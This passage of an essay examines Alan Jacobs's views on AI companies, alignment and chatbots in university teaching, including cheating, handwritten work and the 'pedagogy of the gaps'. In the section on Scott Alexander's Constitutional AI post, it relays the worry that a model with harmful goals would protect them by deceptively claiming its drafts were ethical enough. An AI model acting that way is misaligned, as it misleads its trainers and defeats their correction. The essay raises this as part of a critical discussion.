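The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI is normal at all. By their account, he answered that AI has risks that even its developers don't know about, and that these could justify "extraordinary" measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that such restrictions are burdensome and easy to get around,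 and that governments should strengthen defences throughout society instead.

In the same reply they pointed out that their argument about jobs doesn't apply to misuse, because employers take years to reorganise work around a new tool but an attacker can use it at once. So the slow adoption that makes AI look normal offers no protection against hacking, which is what Jacobs had bet on.

### The reply to Scott Alexander

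Jacobs's one direct comment on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want or what is good, is a short 2023 reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander's *Constitutional AI* (2023), published on Astral Codex Ten, describes Anthropic's method for training a model. The model first drafts answers to many questions, some of them potentially harmful, and is then prompted to rewrite each draft to be more ethical. Further training makes its answers more like the rewrites and less like the drafts.

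Alexander then imagined a perfected version of this and concluded that a superintelligence would behave very ethically because it would understand ethics very well. Jacobs asked in response whether professors of ethics are the most ethical people. He added that many sociopaths understand ethics very well, because they need to know what others think is good in order to manipulate them.

This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't answer Alexander, whose claim was conditional. He had written that alignment would be solved if developers could connect a system's knowledge of ethics to its motivation, so that it wanted to do what it knew people would approve of. Jacobs quoted this condition but set aside the language of motivation as "wildly inappropriate". Without the condition, Alexander seems to be saying that understanding is enough, which he had denied earlier in the same post. He observed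 that GPT-4 could write a decent sermon against lying and still give false answers, because its knowledge doesn't affect its behaviour unless its designers connect the two.

Jacobs may be right that a program has no motives, but Alexander could drop the word and describe what training makes a model tend to do. The method then seems more like practice than a course in ethics, since training repeatedly pushes the model toward better answers. That is fairly close to Jacobs's own view that people learn how to behave more by habit than by argument.

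Alexander's own doubts about the method are more serious. He thought that, as designed, it would make little progress toward alignment. A system that already had harmful goals would protect them, perhaps by claiming that its first draft was ethical enough.

### Stewards, exploiters and a business model

Jacobs is much surer about the companies than about the technology. Early in 2023, in *question and answer*, he asked how much harm chatbots would have to do before a technology company took one off the market. He thought a publicly traded company might do it if the stock market collapsed, but he couldn't imagine a privately held one doing it for anything "short of legislative action". He thought these companies believed in moving fast and breaking things, and he expected them to say that their bots could improve only through repeated releases. He later noted that Microsoft had "lobotomized"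 its erratic Bing chatbot but hadn't taken it down.

In *two summative thoughts about AI*, Jacobs divided those working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, into "stewards" and "exploiters". The stewards see themselves as custodians of an ever-growing power, and the exploiters want to use it to get rich. Jacobs wrote that he would have watched developments with cautious hope if the stewards had kept even some influence. But he took the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman as their last stand, which is why he vowed to refuse AI.

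So the vow depended on who ran the companies, not on anything a chatbot had done. His later use of Claude would make more sense if he had decided that Anthropic's leaders were stewards after all, but he doesn't say so.

In *AI Week!*, apparently from the autumn of 2024, Jacobs complained that Baylor's programme of AI events would make people "feel really good about the giant AI companies". He wanted the university to discuss how the companies want to make everyone dependent on them, how they profit from other people's words, sounds and images, and how their data centres damage the environment. He wrote that the companies "extract and exploit", and that they do so "intrinsically, necessarily". He called the environmental damage "sure to come", though a year later he told Mounk that nothing is inevitable.

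Jacobs made his most serious accusation on 28 August 2025 in *the AI business model*, which is about teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. He argued that AI companies do enormous damage and then offer to repair it. In his account, the companies want users to have suicidal thoughts so that they can profit from the treatment, but they don't want teenagers to die, because they would lose customers.

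As evidence, Jacobs accurately quoted OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two days earlier. In it, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

But OpenAI wrote nothing about taking a share of the professionals' fees. Jacobs asked whether it would and answered, "Of course it will." He then inferred from this supposed income that the company wanted to cause the distress. He left out other plans in the same announcement with no obvious way to make money, including one-click access to emergency services, messages to friends or relatives, and parental controls.

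Jacobs is therefore inferring the motive, and nothing in OpenAI's announcement shows that anyone there wanted users to have suicidal thoughts. The announcement does support the lesser but still serious charge that OpenAI was offering a product to vulnerable people while knowing that its protections were less reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI has since reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that can alert an adult user's chosen contact if the user seems to be in danger. Jacobs could say that he expected this, because he had predicted that the companies would keep adjusting their algorithms to reduce the number of deaths. But if both the failures and the repairs count as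 evidence for his theory, it is hard to see what could count against it.

His 2023 prediction is easier to check. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This fits Jacobs's belief that such companies withdraw products only when a government makes them, though one forced withdrawal can't show that no company would do so voluntarily. He was wrong about the means, since the department used existing powers rather than a new law from Congress. Three weeks before the withdrawal, Kapoor and Narayanan were arguing against government restrictions on what AI companies can release.

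OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training that year. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run of such training on hold. It paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in August that it was not pausing customer-facing products, so its actions did not contradict the prediction that a private company would not voluntarily take its chatbot off the market.

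The pauses do count against Jacobs's reasons, because a company committed to moving fast and breaking things would have kept training. He later doubted that anyone as rich as these companies could lose "either in the courts or through legislation", but he overlooked government departments, one of which, acting alone, kept Anthropic's best models off the market for nineteen days.

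## Why he keeps chatbots out of his classroom

In the summer of 2023, Baylor's provost, Nancy Brickhouse, wrote to the faculty to ask how they could help students use AI in ways that were "both powerful and ethical". She expected AI to shape the students' future profoundly and thought the university had a responsibility to prepare them for it. She suggested that ChatGPT could help students find information, come up with ideas and improve their grammar, vocabulary and style, and that teachers could plan lessons with it and discuss its ethics with their classes.

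Jacobs answered on 31 July in *on technologies and trust*. He imagined a culinary school that teaches students to use HelloFresh, which delivers boxes of ingredients with recipes, because such services aren't going away. The students would ask why they should pay to learn something they could do on their own. Jacobs thought he would have no good answer if his own students asked the same question about lessons in using ChatGPT.

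Jacobs also used the comparison to warn about dependence. Cooks who know only HelloFresh may do well until the company doubles its prices, and then discover that they can't shop for food or adapt a recipe. Jacobs quoted the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who expects AI companies to subsidise their services until people rely on them and then make those people pay. By then, Jacobs added, former students may no longer have time to learn what they skipped at university.

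He would rather teach students to read carefully, put their ideas in order and present them clearly. He thinks these abilities make people "more free", which is how he understands the phrase "liberal arts". He wants students to think "in the company of well-chosen companions" and to learn how to choose those companions, but he doesn't promise that they will learn to think for themselves.

The cooking comparison supports teaching cooking first, but a cooking school could still mention meal kits, since a trained cook can use one on a busy evening without forgetting how to shop. Jacobs, who learned to write long before chatbots existed, similarly lets Claude punctuate his dictation. The provost could therefore accept his priorities and still want some teaching about chatbots later. But the hard part of using a chatbot well is noticing when it is wrong, and students learn to do that mainly by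 studying the subject.

Jacobs didn't expect to persuade many students, because the university's leaders were telling them something different and his way involved more work. Citing his earlier essay on what he calls the "Elon Effect", he wrote that the central questions were about "communal integrity and wholeness", not technology. Students had to decide whom in the university to trust.

### The pedagogy of the gaps

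For a while, Jacobs's assignments protected him from chatbot-written work. He had begun to give up the standard research essay about fifteen years earlier, because he could no longer bear to grade such predictable work. Instead, his students wrote dialogues between literary theorists, prepared critical editions or explained short passages in detail. In mid-2023 he noted in *the day of reckoning* that language models couldn't yet do any of this, and that his main challenge was to avoid smugness. In a micro.blog thread that dancohen started, a teacher planning courses at Northeastern University described Jacobs's dialogues and critical editions as "AI-resistant".

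Jacobs's odd assignments were already becoming less effective against cheating when he wrote *Chatbots and the Problems of Life* for The Hedgehog Review in June 2024. The essay treats chatbots as the latest development to make "commissioning", the British term for getting someone else to do your academic work, easier and cheaper. Before the internet, a student had to plan ahead, find somebody capable and offer something in return, such as money, drugs or cleaning a filthy apartment. Then online services began selling essays from stock, universities bought software such as Turnitin to catch them, and the sellers promised essays that the software would miss. Jacobs's assignments made commissioning difficult again, because no one kept a stock of conversations between Dostoevsky and Jane Austen. Chatbots made it easy and almost free. Even students who weren't committed cheats could turn to them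 when exhausted or anxious just before a deadline.

Jacobs tried his assignments on ChatGPT and Gemini. A dialogue between Michel Foucault and Judith Butler on gender and power came out very well. ChatGPT's letter from Austen to Dostoevsky was boilerplate, but Gemini's was so good that he read it with "admiration and despair". Both failed only at the close explanation of a passage. He asked them to analyze some lines about affliction by the French philosopher Simone Weil without paraphrasing, but they paraphrased however he worded the request.

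He took little comfort from this. The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer wrote from a Nazi prison about a "God of the gaps", who has a place only where human knowledge fails and so matters less as knowledge grows. Jacobs saw that he was drifting into a "pedagogy of the gaps", in which he would assign whatever chatbots did badly. Such a teacher will run out of assignments as chatbots improve, and until then he will be choosing them based on the software's weaknesses rather than what students need to learn.

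Jacobs decided to assume that chatbots would eventually be able to do any assignment. That assumption now looks sensible. In *Student AI use* (2026), a teacher predicted that within about a year ordinary students could have an AI agent find sources, outline an essay and write it as slowly and haphazardly as a person would, without being detected.

Jacobs considered two responses. One was to have students do all their work in class, away from internet-connected devices. He thought this was another pedagogy of the gaps, because it restricted teaching for reasons that had "nothing to do with one's educational goals". The other was to set whatever work he thought best and ask his students which "problems of life" made them turn to chatbots instead of doing it. He took the phrase from T. S. Eliot, who complained in 1944 that people with mechanised minds look for engineering solutions to such problems.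 Jacobs wasn't sure he had the courage for the second response. It also leaves open how a teacher should grade the essays students hand in after that conversation.

### Does formation escape "remainder humanism"?

In 2025 Jacobs reprinted the passage about Bonhoeffer in *two quotations on the humanism of leftovers*, beneath a quotation from the scholar Leif Weatherby. Weatherby uses "remainder humanism" to mean the habit of saying that machines can do something "but we can do it better or more truly". Each time the machines improve, people who argue this way have less left to call human. Weatherby thinks fluent chatbots brought the habit to a dead end. He accuses boosters and doomers of it too, because they assume that machines will be better at everything and then ask what humanity should do with what little remains. Jacobs added no comment, but the pairing suggests that he saw the pedagogy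 of the gaps as the same mistake in a classroom.

An argument from formation, the shaping of a person's habits, abilities and character, mostly avoids the mistake because it doesn't compare people with machines. Jacobs quotes Robert Gehl, who says that letting a chatbot do one's coursework is like going to the gym and asking a robot to lift the weights. People still go to the gym even though forklifts have long been stronger than they are. Likewise, if an essay is exercise for the student, it doesn't matter whether a chatbot can write a better one.

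But students still need a reason to do this exercise, and some of the reasons Jacobs gives bring the comparison back. He warns them that their lack of skill will embarrass them in a job interview, or in a new job that keeps them away from a computer. That is true only while people sometimes have to manage without a chatbot, and that may change too. His argument is stronger when he tells them that reading and writing well will make them more alert and their judgements more nuanced. Weatherby's criticism applies more to what Jacobs says outside the classroom, where he claims that language models only simulate the products of thinking, while people actually think. That is very close to saying that people do it "more truly".

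### William A. and the false grade

A Tennessee court case gave Jacobs an extreme example of schoolwork without formation. William A., who is dyslexic, graduated from high school with a 3.4 grade-point average but couldn't read or even spell his own name. Writing for a federal appeals court in *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System*, Judge Kethledge (2025) described how William produced a paper. He dictated his topic, pasted the words into a program like ChatGPT, copied the resulting paper into his own document and ran it through Grammarly to fix the style. The school gave him 24 extra hours for every assignment, so he could do this at home.

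The school argued that William's grades and his progress from one year to the next showed that it had educated him. In *William A. and the future*, Jacobs summed up this defence as "Literacy is optional to education". The court rejected it too. Kethledge wrote that the school's accommodations had helped William learn the mathematics curriculum, but that his workarounds for reading "simply did the work for him". The court upheld an order for 888 hours of tutoring.

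Chatbots didn't cause William's illiteracy. He tested below the tenth percentile for reading fluency in all three years of middle school, which he finished before ChatGPT existed, and a high school teacher warned administrators, "This kid can't read." The school kept working on fluency when he hadn't yet learned how letters represent sounds. The software helped keep his grades up, and failing grades might have made the school act sooner. Most students at Baylor can read, but a grade could hide their weaknesses in the same way.

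### Lying, talents and temptation

Jacobs thinks that a teacher who gives a student credit for a chatbot's work shares in the deception. In *a word to my students*, first published on 19 August 2025, he asks his students whether a rule against chatbots would change what they do. He expects some to admit that it wouldn't, and others to mean to obey until their friends copy and paste their answers and go out for tacos. He argues that breaking the rule is cheating, and that cheating is lying because students present work they haven't done as their own. If he fails to catch them, he will vouch for skills they don't have and become "complicit in your lie".

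He then turns to the parable of the talents, in which a master entrusts money to his servants, rewards the two who increase it and condemns the one who buries it. Jacobs wants his students to multiply their gifts rather than leave his class as they came, with only a little more practice at writing prompts. When he revised the post, he added "and significantly lower cognitive function", a much stronger claim that he doesn't develop.

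His last reason is that he doesn't want his assignments to become "a proximate occasion of sin", a term from Catholic moral theology for circumstances likely to lead a person into sin. "I don't want to be your tempter," he tells his students, and he concludes that he is obliged "as a teacher and a Christian" to keep chatbots out as best he can.

A secular teacher could accept most of this. Lying is wrong on almost any view, grades should be accurate, and temptations are easier to resist when they're out of reach. The Christian premises matter to how far a teacher's responsibility goes. A secular teacher might say that students are adults, and that those who cheat after a clear warning have made their own choice. That answer isn't enough for Jacobs if he believes that tempting people wrongs them even when they give in willingly. According to the parable, people also hold their abilities in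 trust. Someone who doesn't believe this might think that a student who decides writing isn't worth the trouble is making a mistake, but not that the student is failing in a duty to God.

Jacobs's belief in the Powers gives him another reason to doubt that warnings will work, but in *where hope lies* he explains why he still has hope for students. He had just taught *The Brothers Karamazov*, whose tenth book turns from the ruined Karamazov family to a group of boys. The boys show the same rage and pride, but their characters are still forming, so the kindly Alyosha Karamazov may be able to change their lives. Jacobs insists that as a Christian he gives up on no one. His favourite saint, Martin of Tours, told Satan that even he could be redeemed if he repented. A secular teacher could equally choose to concentrate on the young.

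His remarks on idolatry come from *unsimulated*, an early post about the idea that everyone lives in a computer simulation. People tend to picture the mind as the leading machine of their day. Descartes compared the brain to a hydraulic pump, and Freud compared it to a steam engine. Jacobs thinks such comparisons are always wrong. He quotes John Calvin, who called the mind "a perpetual forge of idols", and enjoys that Calvin's own image comes from a workshop. Jacobs doesn't apply this to teaching in the post, but students who think of their minds as machines for producing answers have little reason not to use a faster machine. Anyone can take that as a warning about metaphors, though calling it idolatry makes sense only if there is a God for people to replace with a machine.

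### Pen and paper

Jacobs now teaches in a way he doubted in 2024. In *excerpt from a letter to a friend*, from late 2025, he describes what he and other humanities teachers in Baylor's Honors College do "to banish the LLM demons". Several colleagues give handwritten exams in thin booklets called blue books. A couple buy their students cheap notebooks for copying out passages from their reading. Jacobs hands out pages with very wide margins and asks students to fill them with notes until they look like Balzac's galley proofs. He says almost all the students think it's cool, and that they know he is protecting them from temptations they couldn't resist.

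Assigning annotations doesn't stop students from using chatbots if they have a screen. In *that's still how it goes, everybody still knows*, Jacobs quotes a high school student in New York who watched a classmate paste a chapter of Frederick Douglass's *Narrative* into ChatGPT during a lesson and get annotations to hand in.

On 23 April 2026, in *tools, jobs*, Jacobs wrote that his use of paper was "not about 'banning AI'" and that learning to read, write and think with pen and paper is valuable whatever chatbots can do. He also pointed to repeated studies that associate reading on paper with better comprehension. Those studies compare paper with screens, so they support putting laptops away, but they don't compare students who use chatbots with students who don't.

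This only partly answers his 2024 objection. He gave take-home exams before chatbots became a threat, so chatbots evidently did push him toward paper. But teachers who adopt a practice for a defensive reason can keep it because it is good.

*tools, jobs* is a reply to another teacher, Justin Neuman, who lets his students open their laptops in class. Neuman asks them to put their phones face down, to treat the next ninety minutes as surgeons treat scrubbing in, and to bring their attention back when it drifts. Jacobs guessed that nearly all of Neuman's students look at something else every two or three minutes on average. Neuman also wants students to learn the difference between using AI to gather research and having it make their argument. Jacobs replied that they already understand the difference, and that they choose to hand over the argument because it leaves more time for watching *Severance*.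 In his own classroom, students look at books, paper, the whiteboard and one another, because there is almost nothing else to look at.

Jacobs admits that his figures are guesses, though other teachers have also found that explanations achieve little. Reagle (2026), who encourages students to use AI for learning, described two or so students who kept handing in careless AI-generated work after he had taken off points and warned them. Clay Shirky, who helps New York University's faculty adapt to digital tools, had advised professors to stress the link between effort and learning. In an essay that Jacobs quotes, Shirky wrote that they were doing so and finding that it didn't work as well as they had hoped. Jacobs had a similar problem before ChatGPT, when the pandemic forced him to email reading quizzes and several students confessed that they had cheated.

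Neuman's approach has one advantage that Jacobs doesn't discuss. Students who leave a room without screens go back to a world full of them, where they will have to manage their own attention. Jacobs deals with the temptation by keeping it at a distance. In *the daily driver*, an August 2025 post, he describes working in an old easy chair with books, pens and a voice recorder, while the nearest device that can browse the internet sits across the room. He recognises that many people can't detach themselves from the internet that much.

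Writing on paper in class also has a drawback. Times Higher Education's *Return of handwritten essays is a hopeless response to ChatGPT* agrees with Jacobs that AI detectors and honour codes lead to an endless game of cat and mouse, but it rejects blue books as well. A student writing by hand for an hour can show what she knows and how quickly she can organise it, but she doesn't have a week to abandon one argument and find a better one. Jacobs values that kind of struggle more than almost anything else in writing, and it is the hardest kind to fit into a supervised classroom.

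### Struggle and scale

Jacobs doubts that students can appreciate the value of difficult work while they are doing it. In 2023 his friend Richard Gibson argued that teachers should show students how "slow, often arduous work" had changed their own lives for the better. "My heart says Yes," Jacobs answered in *I'm no Mr. Miyagi*, but he thought it was impossible. In *The Karate Kid*, Mr. Miyagi teaches a boy named Daniel by making him wax cars, and Daniel discovers only later that he has been learning karate. Jacobs imagines a stranger offering Daniel a free machine called WaxGPT halfway through the job. Daniel would probably take it, although he admires Miyagi and asked to be his pupil. Most of Jacobs's students see his assignments as "mere impediments", and those who thank him do so years later.

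An experiment by Steven Most and Nathan Clout of the University of New South Wales gives Gibson some support. Bruff reports in *Victorian chatbots, too many metrics, writing with AI* that two groups heard the same recorded lecture. The researchers told one group a relatable story about the lecturer and told the other that the voice was AI. The groups did equally well on a quiz, but those who thought the lecturer was human were keener to learn more about the topic. Nobody in the experiment studied with a chatbot, and being curious after one lecture is much easier than waxing cars for a week. Still, the result suggests that students' sense of who is teaching them can affect their motivation before they have seen any results of their own.

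If Jacobs is right about Daniel, the explanation Jacobs gave his students in 2025 won't persuade many of them either. That helps explain why he uses paper, which works even on students who aren't yet convinced.

A whole university would probably find it harder to teach as he does. The music writer Ted Gioia proposed in *5 Ways to Stop AI Cheating* that universities copy the Oxford he attended, where he wrote every paper by hand and professors questioned him in their offices. Jacobs wrote in *the plusses and minuses of Gioiatopia* that under this plan an introductory sociology class of 200 students would become ten classes of 20, which would need ten seminar rooms and several more teachers. A university might have to do this about fifty times. Gioia recalled that Oxford also failed many students. Most American universities are competing for a shrinking number of applicants, and Jacobs thinks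 none of them would spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a system designed to lose more students.

These costs are a stronger objection to tutorials than to handwriting. Two hundred students can sit a supervised written exam in one hall, even in microeconomics or organic chemistry, the subjects for which Jacobs asks what the equivalent of a blue book would be. The novelist Neal Stephenson, whom Jacobs has quoted on this, thinks universities could bring back such exams "tomorrow", and that little stands in the way except inertia and parents who don't want their children seriously challenged. Exams would at least show whether students had learned something, even if they couldn't replace the long conversations that Gioia remembers.

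When chatbots were new, Jacobs hoped they might take over the routine writing and marking of papers and leave teachers and students free to learn. By 2024 he was less hopeful, and expected universities to use them to save money instead. The historian Cameron Blevins had calculated that a customised chatbot could cut the time needed to grade an essay from 15 or 20 minutes to two or three. But Blevins worried that administrators would use the savings to hire fewer instructors. Jacobs agreed, and predicted in *automating bullshit jobs* that universities would "keep the bullshit and get rid of the humans".

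He also blames the students' circumstances. In his reply to Gioia he says they want an enjoyable few years, some knowledge and a credential that leads to a good job, and that chatbots let them have the enjoyment and the credential together. He says they know they are learning little and regret it. He guesses that far fewer than one applicant in a hundred would want what Gioia describes, and expects the kind of learning they both prize to survive mainly outside universities. His own students' enthusiasm for paper is consistent with this, because they had already chosen an honours programme and he was asking them only to write in the margins, which didn't put their degrees at risk.
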